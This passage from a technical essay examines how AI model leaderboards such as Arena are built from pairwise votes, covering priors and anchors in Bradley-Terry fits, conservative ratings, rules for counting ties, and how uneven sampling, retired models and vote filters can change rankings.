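Publishers often fix the scale by giving one model a set rating. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), for example, fits 1,795,852 battles and sets gpt-4-0613 to 1000. Setting this rating after the fit leaves the order unchanged, whether or not the fit used a penalty. But if the reference model's rating is fixed at zero before a penalised fit, and the penalty pulls every other model towards zero, the reference model becomes the centre of the prior.

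An anchor also makes changes over time easier to interpret. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), Mistral Large's Bradley-Terry score rose from 1731 to 1755 when a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B joined a pool of eleven models, while its TrueSkill score rose by only 0.1. The paper takes such differences as evidence that TrueSkill is more stable, but the gaps between models are a better test, because the two methods use different scales and a 24-point gain for every model would leave their relative strength unchanged.

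Even without a penalty, the anchor affects the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each rating. Wu and colleagues show this with a survey in which 52 people compared 21 online activities. The software used the first activity in the data, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference. It had appeared in only 8 of 750 comparisons, so its position relative to the rest was uncertain. Fixing its score at zero gave it no uncertainty and gave every other activity a very wide interval. When Wu and colleagues instead required the scores to add up to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had the wide interval and most of the others had fairly narrow ones. They recommend this constraint and prove that it gives the smallest possible sum of variances. The estimated gaps between activities were the same either way.

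### Conservative ratings

Some rankings order models by a conservative rating, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation, usually three. The ranking site described in LLM Stats' *How we measure AI* (2026) rates models with TrueSkill and publishes only the mean minus three standard deviations. The site explains that a model with one winning streak has a large standard deviation, so it cannot rank high until more votes confirm its strength. LLM Stats describes the result as a lower bound at 99.7% confidence. For a normal distribution, 99.7% is the probability of being within three standard deviations of the mean in either direction, and the confidence for the lower bound alone is 99.87%.

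This rule lowers new models' ratings much more than the priors in the table do. X's standard error is 129 points, so its conservative rating is 382 − 388, or about −7, which puts it below an opponent it beat 18 times out of 20. Y's standard error is 15 points and its conservative rating is 255. If X kept winning 90% of its battles, it would overtake Y after about 34 battles under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 174 points, but only after about 190 under the conservative rule.

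The sample ratings that LMArena publishes with its Arena-Rank software show the effect on real votes. Among the ten models listed, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 is sixth by rating, with 1,074.8 points and a standard deviation of 5.2. Subtracting three standard deviations from each model's rating moves it to eighth, behind DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. The top five stay in the same order, but the gap between second and fourth place narrows from 18 points to 4.

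Conservative ratings also depend on which model is the reference, and changing it can reverse the order. With the common opponent as the reference, Y leads X by 262 points. If X is the reference instead, its rating is zero with no standard error, and Y's is −80 with a standard error of 130. Subtracting three standard errors puts Y at about −472, below X. Publishers who use this rule with a Bradley-Terry fit should therefore state how they fixed the scale.

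### Lucky newcomers and strong ones

The argument for a prior is that a model with few battles can top the ranking by luck. A model exactly as strong as Y would win at least 18 of 20 battles about 40% of the time. Without a prior, if ten such models each joined with 20 battles, the chance that at least one ranked above Y would be over 99%. A site that adds many models would therefore keep putting lucky ones at the top of its list, which attracts the most attention. The same reasoning supports a prior on rare failures in a safety ranking, because a model with no failures in 20 tests could still fail.

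The case against the prior is that its pull depends on how long a model has been on the site. X has a better record than Y, and the votes alone are best explained by X being stronger. X's developer could reasonably object to second place if the only reason for it is that X has had fewer battles. The prior also predictably pulls strong new models down and weak ones up. Arena's oldest models are still near the bottom of its list, so the average of such a pool is well below the level of a new leading model.

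I would not expect one answer to suit every use. — 

A strong prior suits a buyer choosing a model for years of use, who loses little by waiting for more votes. It is less suitable for someone looking for promising new models to test, who loses more if a good one goes unnoticed.

### What ranking software does by default

Settings differ widely between published tools, and the same printed number can mean different things.

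- Scorio, a Python package for ranking models, has a plain Bradley-Terry function without a prior, which only limits log-strengths to between −30 and 30 (about 5,200 rating points either way). A separate function adds a normal prior with variance 1 by default. Its standard deviation is 174 points, narrow enough to reverse X and Y if the centre is their common opponent.
- The code for BigCodeArena, an arena for programs written by AI models, switches the penalty off. If there are fewer than two battles, it gives every model 1000.
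- *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, also fits without regularisation.
- *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$. This equals a prior with a standard deviation of 1,228 points, which would lower X by only about 4 points.
- The basic example for Arena-Rank sets no prior or penalty. LMArena says that the package powers all its rankings and describes its reweighting and confidence intervals, but the announcement does not mention a prior.

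The logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies a squared penalty unless the user turns it off. If a script codes the two models in a battle as +1 and −1, this penalty is equivalent to a prior with a standard deviation of 174 points. If it codes them as plus and minus $\ln 10$, which is convenient for the chess scale, the standard deviation is 400 points. Glickman's baseball fit used software that averages the loss over all games, so its setting of 0.01 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 12 in the formula used here, about 1,200 times as strong as the 0.01 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Publishing the prior's standard deviation in rating points would avoid this confusion.

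### Choosing the strength, and when it stops mattering

One way to choose $\delta$ is to decide how much a single result should count. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, adding $\delta$ wins and $\delta$ losses to A's record against B gives A a chance of $(1+\delta)/(1+2\delta)$ of winning again. Glickman suggests picking that chance first and solving for $\delta$. A chance of 75% gives $\delta = 0.5$, and 99% gives $\delta = 1/98$.

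With more votes, analysts can use the data to choose the prior's strength. They divide the battles into ten parts, fit the ratings on nine with a given strength, and measure how well those ratings predict the tenth. After repeating this for each part and each candidate strength, they choose the strength that predicts best. Glickman warns that this choice can be unstable in small datasets, and that a flat curve of predictive performance against strength means many strengths predict about equally well. Standard errors from the final fit leave out the uncertainty about the strength, which a bootstrap includes only if it repeats the whole selection.

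The held-out battles should resemble those the ratings will be used to predict. In a random tenth of an arena's votes, most battles involve models with long records, for which the prior hardly matters. A better test for new models would be to keep only the first 20 battles of some established models, fit the ratings, and predict those models' remaining battles.

A minimum number of votes is simpler and easier to explain. It keeps X off the list until it has enough votes, so the publisher need not claim that X is weaker than Y. *Age of LLM* (2026), a tournament in which models play a strategy game, presents its ranking as preliminary because the confidence intervals of the top three models overlap. It recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped, and repeated runs before anyone treats the order as stable. However, a minimum does not guarantee a finite rating, because a model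 can still be unbeaten when it reaches the minimum.

The table shows how quickly each rule loses its effect for a model that wins 90% of its battles against an opponent rated zero:

| Battles | No prior | Normal prior, 347 points | Normal prior, 174 points | Estimate minus three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 382 | 339 | 267 | −7 |
| 100 | 382 | 372 | 346 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 382 | 381 | 378 | 327 |
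| 10,000 | 382 | 382 | 381 | 364 |

When a model has many battles, a normal prior moves its rating toward the prior's centre by about $\beta/(s^2\,n\,p(1-p))$ in log-odds. Here $\beta$ is the rating's distance from the centre and $s$ is the prior's standard deviation, both in log-odds, $n$ is the number of battles, and $p$ is the typical win chance. The average model on Arena's November 2026 list had about 43,000 battles. If such a model is 200 points above the centre and its battles are nearly even, a prior with a standard deviation of 174 points lowers its rating by about 0.02 points. With 500 battles, the rating would fall by 1.6 points, which is close to the 2-point gap between sixth and eighth place on that list.

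## How ties are counted

A prior loses its influence as votes accumulate, but a tie rule does not, because ties keep arriving along with the other votes. They are common, too. In the Arena votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses, 18.7% are ties and another 17.0% are votes for "both are bad". (Some publishers also call two models tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Here a tie is always the outcome of a single battle.)

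The Bradley-Terry formula has no room for a tie, since the two win chances it gives add up to 100%. Someone who fits it to real votes has several options:

- Count each tie as half a win for both models, as Arena does.
- Discard ties and fit only the decisive battles, those that one model won.
- Handle "both are bad" differently from other ties.
- Extend the formula with a chance of a tie. The two standard extensions are the Rao-Kupper method of 1967 and the Davidson method of 1970.

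Projects that start from scores must first decide how close two scores have to be to count as equal. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) treats almost equal results on a dataset as a tie. After identifying ties this way, a project still needs one of the rules above to count them.

### A rank flip with 100 battles each

Suppose models X and Y have each fought 100 battles against the same opponent. X has 50 wins, 10 losses and 40 ties. Y has 72 wins, 23 losses and 5 ties. If ties count as half-wins, X scores 70% and Y scores 74.5%, so Y ranks higher. If ties are excluded, X has won 50 of 60 battles (83%) and Y has won 72 of 95 (76%), so X ranks higher.

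If $t$ is a model's share of ties and $c$ is its share of wins in decisive battles, its half-win score is

$$h = 0.5 + (1-t)(c-0.5)$$

Counting a tie as half a win therefore pulls every model's score towards 50%, especially for models that tie more. The two rules rank X and Y differently only because X ties eight times as often as Y. If both had the same share of ties, the rules would put them in the same order.

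Y wins 72% of the time and loses 23%, while X wins 50% and loses 10%. Y is the better choice for a user who wants the best chance of beating the opponent's answer, and X is better for one who mainly wants to avoid a worse answer.

The two rules would still disagree with more votes. With 100 battles each, neither lead is statistically clear. With 1,000 battles each in the same proportions, counting ties as half-wins would put Y ahead and discarding them would put X ahead, each with more than 99% confidence. A confidence interval computed under one rule does not show that the other rule would reverse the ranking.

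### Formulas that include a chance of a tie

Write $\pi_i = 10^{R_i/400}$ for the strength of model $i$. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both extensions. In the Rao-Kupper method, the chances of a win and a tie are

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

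In this tie model, a voter perceives the difference between two answers with some noise and declares a tie if it is too small to notice. The tie parameter $\nu$ sets this threshold. At $\nu = 1$ there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The Davidson method uses

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{D_{ij}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{D_{ij}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \pi_i + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j} + \pi_j$$

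Dividing by $D_{ij}$ makes the chances of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1. Ties are impossible when $\nu = 0$, and two equal models tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$. In both methods, ties become less likely as the gap between the models grows.

Davidson's formula looks like a compromise between half-wins and discarding, but it is much closer to half-wins. To see why, multiply the probabilities of all the battles. Each win by model $i$ contributes a factor $\pi_i$, and each of its ties contributes $\sqrt{\pi_i}$, or $\pi_i^{1/2}$. If $w_i$ is the model's number of wins, $t_i$ its number of ties, $T$ the number of ties in the whole pool and $n_{ij}$ the number of battles between $i$ and $j$, the likelihood is

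$$L = \frac{\nu^{T}\,\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i + t_i/2}}{\prod_{i<j} D_{ij}^{\,n_{ij}}}$$

Davidson's method uses a model's own results only through $w_i + t_i/2$, its wins plus half its ties. Its ratings differ in size from those of a fit that counts each tie as half a win, because the denominator is different, but both methods rank models with the same schedule in the same order. It therefore puts Y ahead of X.

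The Rao-Kupper method favours Y more. Its tie probability is $(\nu^2-1)$ times the chance of a win times the chance of a loss, so each tie counts in the likelihood as one whole win and one whole loss.

Both results depend on using one $\nu$ for the whole pool. Under Davidson's formula, the chance of winning a decisive battle is $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, whatever $\nu$ is. If every pair of models has its own $\nu$, the fit can match each pair's share of ties exactly without touching the ratings. The ties then carry no information about strength, and the ratings are the same as if someone had discarded them. These are the ratings of X and Y under each rule, with their opponent at zero:

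| Rule | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 147 | 186 | Y |
| One win and one loss each | 102 | 176 | Y |
| Ties discarded | 280 | 198 | X |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 201 | 255 | Y |
| Davidson, one per pair | 280 | 198 | X |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter | 141 | 236 | Y |
| Rao-Kupper, one per pair | 191 | 187 | X |

The publisher of a ranking therefore needs to say how many tie parameters it used, because a reader can't tell from "models ties" alone how the ranking would order X and Y. With one parameter, Davidson's method predicts 23 ties for X and 22 for Y, but the actual counts are 40 and 5. A misfit that large suggests that the order depends on an assumption the data contradict.

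Recording a tie as one win and one loss (second row of the table) is the same as giving each model half a win (first row) only if the software also counts every decisive battle twice. Otherwise a tie has twice the weight of a win.

### How the tie formulas fit Arena's votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 variants of these methods to 1,374,996 Arena battles among 129 models. They give the share of ties as 20.4% in their paper but as over a third in the slides from their 2025 conference talk. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure leaves out "both are bad" votes, since the two kinds of tie together make up 35.7% of the votes in the November 2026 study.

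The researchers found that one tie parameter was too few for so many models. They did not want one for each of the 3,455 pairs that had met, because that many parameters would fit noise. Their solution, the factored tie method, gives each model a few numbers of its own and computes a pair's tie parameter from the numbers of both models. They then measured the typical error in the predicted numbers of wins, losses and ties per pair, both on the votes used for the fit and on a held-out tenth of the data:

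| Method | Error in the fit | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, half-wins | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, ties discarded | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, one tie parameter | 77.3 | 52.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 numbers per model | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 numbers per model | 28.8 | 53.0 |

Ten numbers per model clearly improve on a single tie parameter. Twenty numbers fit the known votes slightly better than ten but predict new votes much worse. The paper reports that its method reduces errors on ties by a factor of about 100, far more than the improvement in this table. That figure seems to measure how closely the fit reproduces each model's overall share of ties, which is easier to match than the number of ties for each pair.

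Bradley-Terry has some of the lowest errors in the table, but they don't show that it is the better method, because it only has to predict wins and losses, while the others also have to predict ties. Ameli and colleagues warn against comparing the likelihoods directly. The table also doesn't show which of the first two rows is better, because the half-win version predicts a count that includes half of the ties and the other version does not.

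The choice made little difference to the order of the models on these votes. The researchers compared the 30 rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and every value was between 0.96 and 1. A value of 0.96 means that two rankings disagree on about 2% of all pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs in this pool. The top models kept their places, and most changes were lower in the ranking. Adding tie parameters changed the ranking less than letting the results of related models vary together.

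### Related models tie more often

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Two versions of the same model tied in 44% of their battles and two sizes from the same generation in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of this difference remained among pairs with similar rating gaps, so closeness in strength explains only part of it. Pairs whose answers used more similar wording also tied more often. A tie can therefore mean that two answers were nearly the same text, rather than different answers of equal merit.

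When voters did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues express this difference as a multiplier on the predicted log-odds, where 1 means the votes were as one-sided as the ratings predict. For two versions of one model, the multiplier was 1.37 with ties discarded and 1.19 with ties counted as half-wins. Under Davidson's method, it was 1.21 when all ties counted and 1.43 when "both are bad" votes were left out.

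The tie rule can therefore affect how large an upgrade looks to a developer. A new version and the old one are the kind of pair that ties most, and counting each tie as half a win makes them look closer than the decisive votes alone do. The overall ranking is less sensitive to the tie rule. When Bakshi and colleagues added parameters for related models and for ties, predictions of held-out votes improved, mostly because of the tie parameters, but the order of the ranking barely changed.

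### Does better prediction justify ignoring ties?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* makes the most direct case for ignoring ties. The study used Arena votes from 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search agents and 30,000 between models that read images. Ties made up 30% to 40% of each set. Four rating methods that update after each battle (Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online form of Bradley-Terry) processed the votes in chronological order, predicting each result before updating. They predicted a tie when the two win chances were close enough. Each method was run twice, once with rating updates after ties and once without, and had to predict ties both times.

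Skipping rating updates for ties improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains are small. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search battles rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of battles at random had almost no effect, so the gain does not come from making fewer updates. The researchers had tuned the margin for predicting a tie with the tie updates included, which if anything favoured the standard rule.

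Some of the 1.1% gain for Bradley-Terry may come from removing ties that were overweighted. Following Arena's old code, the online version applies both a win update and a loss update for each tie, which moves the ratings twice as far as a half-win would. Overweighting can't explain all of the benefit of removing ties, because the Elo version used ordinary half-wins and gained more.

The study then examined what ties reflect. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely as usual on prompts scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings was barely related to how often they tied. Ties were less common only for the largest tenth of gaps, by 4% to 11%. This is evidence against the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas with one tie parameter, since in both, ties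 become rarer as the gap grows.

The accuracy test can't establish that a ranking should ignore ties, because two tie rules can be equally accurate and still disagree about which model is better. This happens with X and Y when ties are counted as half-wins or discarded. Under both rules, X and Y are clear favourites against their opponent, so unless the margin for a tie is very wide, each rule predicts 200 wins out of 200 and is right 122 times.

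A finer measure of prediction would not settle which tie rule to use either, because each rule best predicts the quantity it was built to match. Discarding ties gives the right win chance for decisive battles (83% and 76%), while counting each tie as half a win gives the right average score over all battles (70% and 74.5%). Choosing a rule by predictive accuracy therefore requires first choosing which quantity to predict, which amounts to choosing the rule. The study does show that a tie on an easy prompt is weak evidence that two models are equally strong, so an online method loses accuracy by pulling their ratings together after each such tie. The study has no comparable test for a fit to all votes at once, where the order of updates has no effect.

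### When both answers are bad

Discarding only the "both are bad" votes can reverse the order of X and Y. Suppose these votes make up the same share of each model's ties, and the remaining ties count as half-wins. X then leads only if that share is above 51%. In the November 2026 study the share was 48%, which would leave Y about 4 points ahead instead of 39.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which predicts a separate ranking for each prompt, keeps the "both are bad" votes and uses them to measure how good a model is in absolute terms as well as relative to others, which the other rules can't do. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed rating of zero to a Rao-Kupper formula, so that a "both are bad" vote becomes more likely as the ratings of the two real models fall. Raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change an ordinary fit, but here it would make the predicted number of these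 votes too low. The votes therefore fix the centre of the scale.

However, an absolute scale depends on the voters' standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* interprets a vote for "both are bad" as meaning that neither answer met the voter's own standard. The share of such votes has risen. Changes in prompts, models and interface explain part of the rise, and the study attributes the rest to more demanding voters. If that is right, an unchanged model would slowly lose points on the absolute scale. Comparisons between models rated in the same period would be less affected.

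### Ties that come from the scoring

When researchers convert scores into head-to-head battles, their rule for what counts as a tie determines how many ties there are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The researchers counted a win only if two scores differed by more than 5 points. Otherwise, they recorded one win and one loss for each model, which gives a tie twice the weight of a win.

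Kirk and colleagues have some evidence for their tie threshold. In a few cases, the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two answers may only reflect inconsistent rating. They recommend a threshold between 5 and 10 but call the choice quite arbitrary. When they varied it, the middle of the ranking changed while the top and bottom stayed stable. They saw the same pattern when they replaced their rating method, which is based on a random walk between models, with Elo, average scores or average win rates. They also varied the regularisation, a number of invented wins for each model, from 0 to 100, and used 1 for their main results.

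The middle of the ranking probably changed because models there tend to have similar scores. The top was stable, but that is little reason to expect a stable top in a ranking whose leaders also have similar scores.

AI judges often produce ties because they use only part of the scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie. In a test on 7,000 pairs of answers, showing the judge both answers together, with ties still allowed, reduced the tie rate from 59.8% under separate scoring to 3.9%.

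In 3,662 pairs, the judge's scores were tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When asked to compare the two answers directly, the judge chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% where the labels differed slightly to 94% where they differed a lot. A tie between two scores of 85 is therefore mostly a product of the scale rather than evidence of equal quality. However, Landesberg cites research in which direct comparison amplified judges' biases on some tasks.

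Ties also make a ranking slower to settle. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared nine systems for detecting toxic comments by whether each classified a comment correctly. Most comments were easy enough that both systems in a pair were right, and 88% of the battles were ties. When ties counted as half-wins, only about 55 Bradley-Terry points separated the first system from the last, although one had an accuracy of 89.5% and the other 75.4%. The order still agreed well with accuracy (rank correlation 0.93).

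In a second experiment, Levtsov and Ustalov replaced a growing share of results with ties in battles between five text generators. When half of the battles were ties, the correlation with the ranking by average score was still 0.8. This suggests that the ranking holds up fairly well when ties remove information, but these ties were spread at random across all models. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when one model ties far more than another, which is why X and Y swap places.

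When ties are random and two models are close in strength, the number of battles needed to tell which is stronger grows in proportion to $1/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the tie rate. A tie rate of 50% doubles the number, and a rate of 88% multiplies it by about eight. Discarding ties doesn't reduce it, because only decisive battles help to separate the models, whether ties are counted or not.

### Choosing a rule and checking it

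The choice of tie rule should start from why voters or judges declare ties in the task. Someone who knows the task can usually tell by reading a sample of a hundred tied battles.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes sense if most ties are between good answers to ordinary prompts and the ranking is meant to predict how much a typical user gains by switching models. When two answers are equally good, the choice of model makes no difference to that user. If the ranking is meant to find the stronger model on prompts where their answers differ in quality, discarding ties or using a method with flexible tie parameters fits better. Under any rule, the published table should have a separate column for "both are bad" votes, since a buyer will want to know how often a model's answer was judged useless.

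When a coarse scale produces ties, the ranking's builder should change the measurement before choosing a tie rule, either by asking the judge to compare answers directly or by averaging several scores for each answer. A score threshold for ties should come from repeated ratings of the same answers, as in PRISM, and the builder should set it before looking at the ranking.

Listing each model's share of ties against similar opponents is an easy first check of whether the choice of tie rule matters. If the shares are nearly equal, the rules will agree except on very close models, and the formula for $h$ shows how close. Suppose one model wins 55% of its decisive battles and ties 35% of the time, and a second model leads it by 2 rating points when ties are discarded. Counting ties as half-wins reverses the order if the second model's tie rate is above 38.5%. For a 10-point lead, its tie rate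 would have to be above 49%.

The second step is to fit the votes twice, once with ties counted as half-wins and once with ties discarded, and list every pair of models that changes order. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks models with both half-wins and Davidson's method. This is a weaker check because both methods rely on the same totals, so they will often agree where discarding ties would give a different order. A bootstrap can then show whether a change in order is more than noise, provided that both rules use the same resampled votes each time. If one model leads in nearly every sample with half-wins and the other leads in nearly every sample without ties, the publisher should report both orders and explain what each one measures.

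## Which votes count, and how much each weighs

The publisher has to decide which votes to include in the fit, and whether a battle between two popular models should count as much as one between two models that rarely meet. These choices matter when one number per model can't describe every pairing, because the ratings then depend on which models were paired and how often.

### A cycle of three models

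Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With 100 battles per pair, each model wins 100 of its 200 battles, and the Bradley-Terry method rates all three equally.

Now suppose the site pairs A with B more often, so that they fight 800 battles while the other two pairs still fight 100 each. A has 480 wins against B and 40 against C, 520 in all. B has 380 wins and C has 100. The fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its real ones. C won exactly half of its battles, with equal numbers against A and B, so its rating must lie midway between theirs. If $d$ is the gap between A and B in log-odds and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, A's wins give

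$$800\,\sigma(d) + 100\,\sigma(d/2) = 520$$

The solution is $d = 0.332$, or 58 rating points. A leads, C is 29 points behind, and B is another 29 points behind C. A is first even though it loses to C 60% of the time. If the 800 battles are between B and C instead, the order is B, A, C. If they are between C and A, it is C, B, A. Whoever chooses the pairings can therefore put any of the three first without changing any votes.

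The confidence interval does not reveal the problem. The 95% margin on the gap between A and B is about 24 points, so A's 58-point lead looks secure, and more votes in the same proportions would make it look even more secure. Comparing predicted and actual results for each pair is a better check. The fit predicts that A will win 54 of its 100 battles with C, but A won 40, a difference that chance alone rarely produces.

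Reweighting removes the effect of some pairs meeting more often than others. If each battle between A and B counts one eighth as much as the others, every pair has the same total weight and the three-way tie returns. But the margin of error on the gap between A and B grows from 24 points to about 37. LMSYS was already reweighting for uneven sampling in 2024. When Arena introduced a stronger version on 23 July 2025, it also reported wider confidence intervals, along with more models sharing a rank.

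Weighting every pair of models equally is still a choice, and it can give little weight to battles among the strongest models. In a pool of 427 models, the 20 strongest form only 190 of the 90,951 possible pairs, so if every pair had votes, battles among those 20 would carry about 0.2% of the total weight. If a single strength scale fits the votes badly, the order at the top would then depend largely on how the leading models do against weak ones. A buyer choosing among the leading models would be better served by a ranking fitted to their battles with each other.

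### Unequal sampling and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of Arena's sampling. It examines about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which began the study after one of its models on the site seemed to appear too rarely.

The study found that sampling rates for Google and OpenAI models reached 34% on some days, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI. OpenAI's models had received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. If models that had almost stopped appearing are counted as retired, Arena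 had retired 80% of proprietary models, nearly 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task to show why retirement matters. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D stayed in throughout, the fit reflected both tasks. When D was retired halfway, the final order changed, with A and D ranked too low and B and C too high.

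If the two tasks are equally common overall, B should win 55% of its battles with D, a gap of 35 points. But if D leaves after a period in which four fifths of the prompts came from the first task, B's win rate against it is 76%, a gap of 200 points. Reweighting can give the old battles more influence, but it can't correct this gap because D has no battles on the newer prompts. Arena's prompts did change over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

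A second simulation gave seven models known strengths and 2,000 battles. The fit recovered the right order when all pairs could meet, but put the bottom four in the wrong order when each model met only a few others. Retiring models moves a pool towards the second case, because old and new models then connect only through chains of shared opponents, and errors accumulate along the chain. With 100 battles between each pair of neighbours of similar strength, the standard error is about 35 points for one gap and about 69 across four. Arena's real pool has far more votes, so this simulation shows a risk but does not estimate the actual error.

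Arena replied that it samples the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of the best models. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% from its own statistics. Much of this dispute is over which models to call open. The published study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, and the combined 38.6% is close to Arena's figure. Arena did not dispute the count of 205 retired models, and promised to mark retired models as such.

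The two sides disagreed more sharply about private testing. The study identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site before the launch of Llama 4, and argued that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best one gets an inflated score. Arena put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar size. After 3,000 votes a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Inflation of this size is much smaller than the 100 points or more that Arena attributed to the study, but it is twice the lead at the top of the November 2026 list. If the test votes stay in the fit, the inflation also fades slowly, with 60% of it left after 2,000 new votes are added to the 3,000 old ones.

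Uneven sampling could also help some companies by giving them more data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena battles. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training on the site's own prompts probably helps a model's rating there at least a little.

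Arena has since changed some of its rules. Starting in September 2025, if a model was on the site anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out Arena's policy as of April 2026. In it, Arena promises a public list of retired models and says that public models are typically equally likely to be selected, but that new and leading models get more battles.

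The policy also states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities. This is true only if every pair that matters has some battles and those battles resemble the ones the ranking is meant to predict. The policy states neither condition. In the three-model cycle, "unbiased" means only that the scores match the result of equal sampling.

Nor is uniform sampling the ideal. Singh and colleagues recommend a rule that Chiang and colleagues had proposed in 2024, which chooses each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about its win rate. For a pair with $n$ votes and variance $v$, that is

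$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes would appear about 22 times as often as a pair with 800 votes and the same variance. Sampling is therefore very uneven, favouring the pairs about which least is known.

### Filters and new sources of votes

Arena has published its changes to the vote data since July 2025. These are the main ones, with the effects that Arena stated at the time:

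| Date | Change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Cap on repeated prompts | About 10% of votes removed |
| 14 July 2025 | Removal of chats that try to reveal a model's identity | Under 4% of votes |
| 23 July 2025 | More weight for rarely sampled battles | Wider intervals, more shared ranks |
| 17 September 2025 | Removal of voters with anomalous patterns | Better ranking quality, no figure |
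| 13 January 2026 | New data pipeline, with filters applied more consistently | Minimal rank changes, larger score shifts where votes are few |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from direct chats | More votes per day, narrower intervals |
| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 rescored on four boards, using votes from 1 July only | None stated |

Some of these changes correct errors, which brings the result closer to what the publisher already said it was measuring. Others alter what the ranking measures, and then there is no fact about which version is right. Arena promises blind votes, so a vote cast after a model has revealed its name is an error by the site's own standard. Arena uses an AI classifier to find such chats. The rare battles between a model and itself, which Arena began to remove in October 2025, are even clearer errors.

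Arena caps repeated prompts by treating the most frequent 0.5% as overrepresented and keeping only a limited number of battles for each. If the repeats come from bots or a single persistent visitor, removing them corrects an error. But many people may ask the same thing, and a ranking of models for everyday use should arguably count a common question as often as people ask it, while a ranking meant to cover a wide range of abilities should not. In the 197,217 single-turn conversations that Singh and colleagues received from Arena, removing duplicates would have cut a monthly average of 20% of the prompts.

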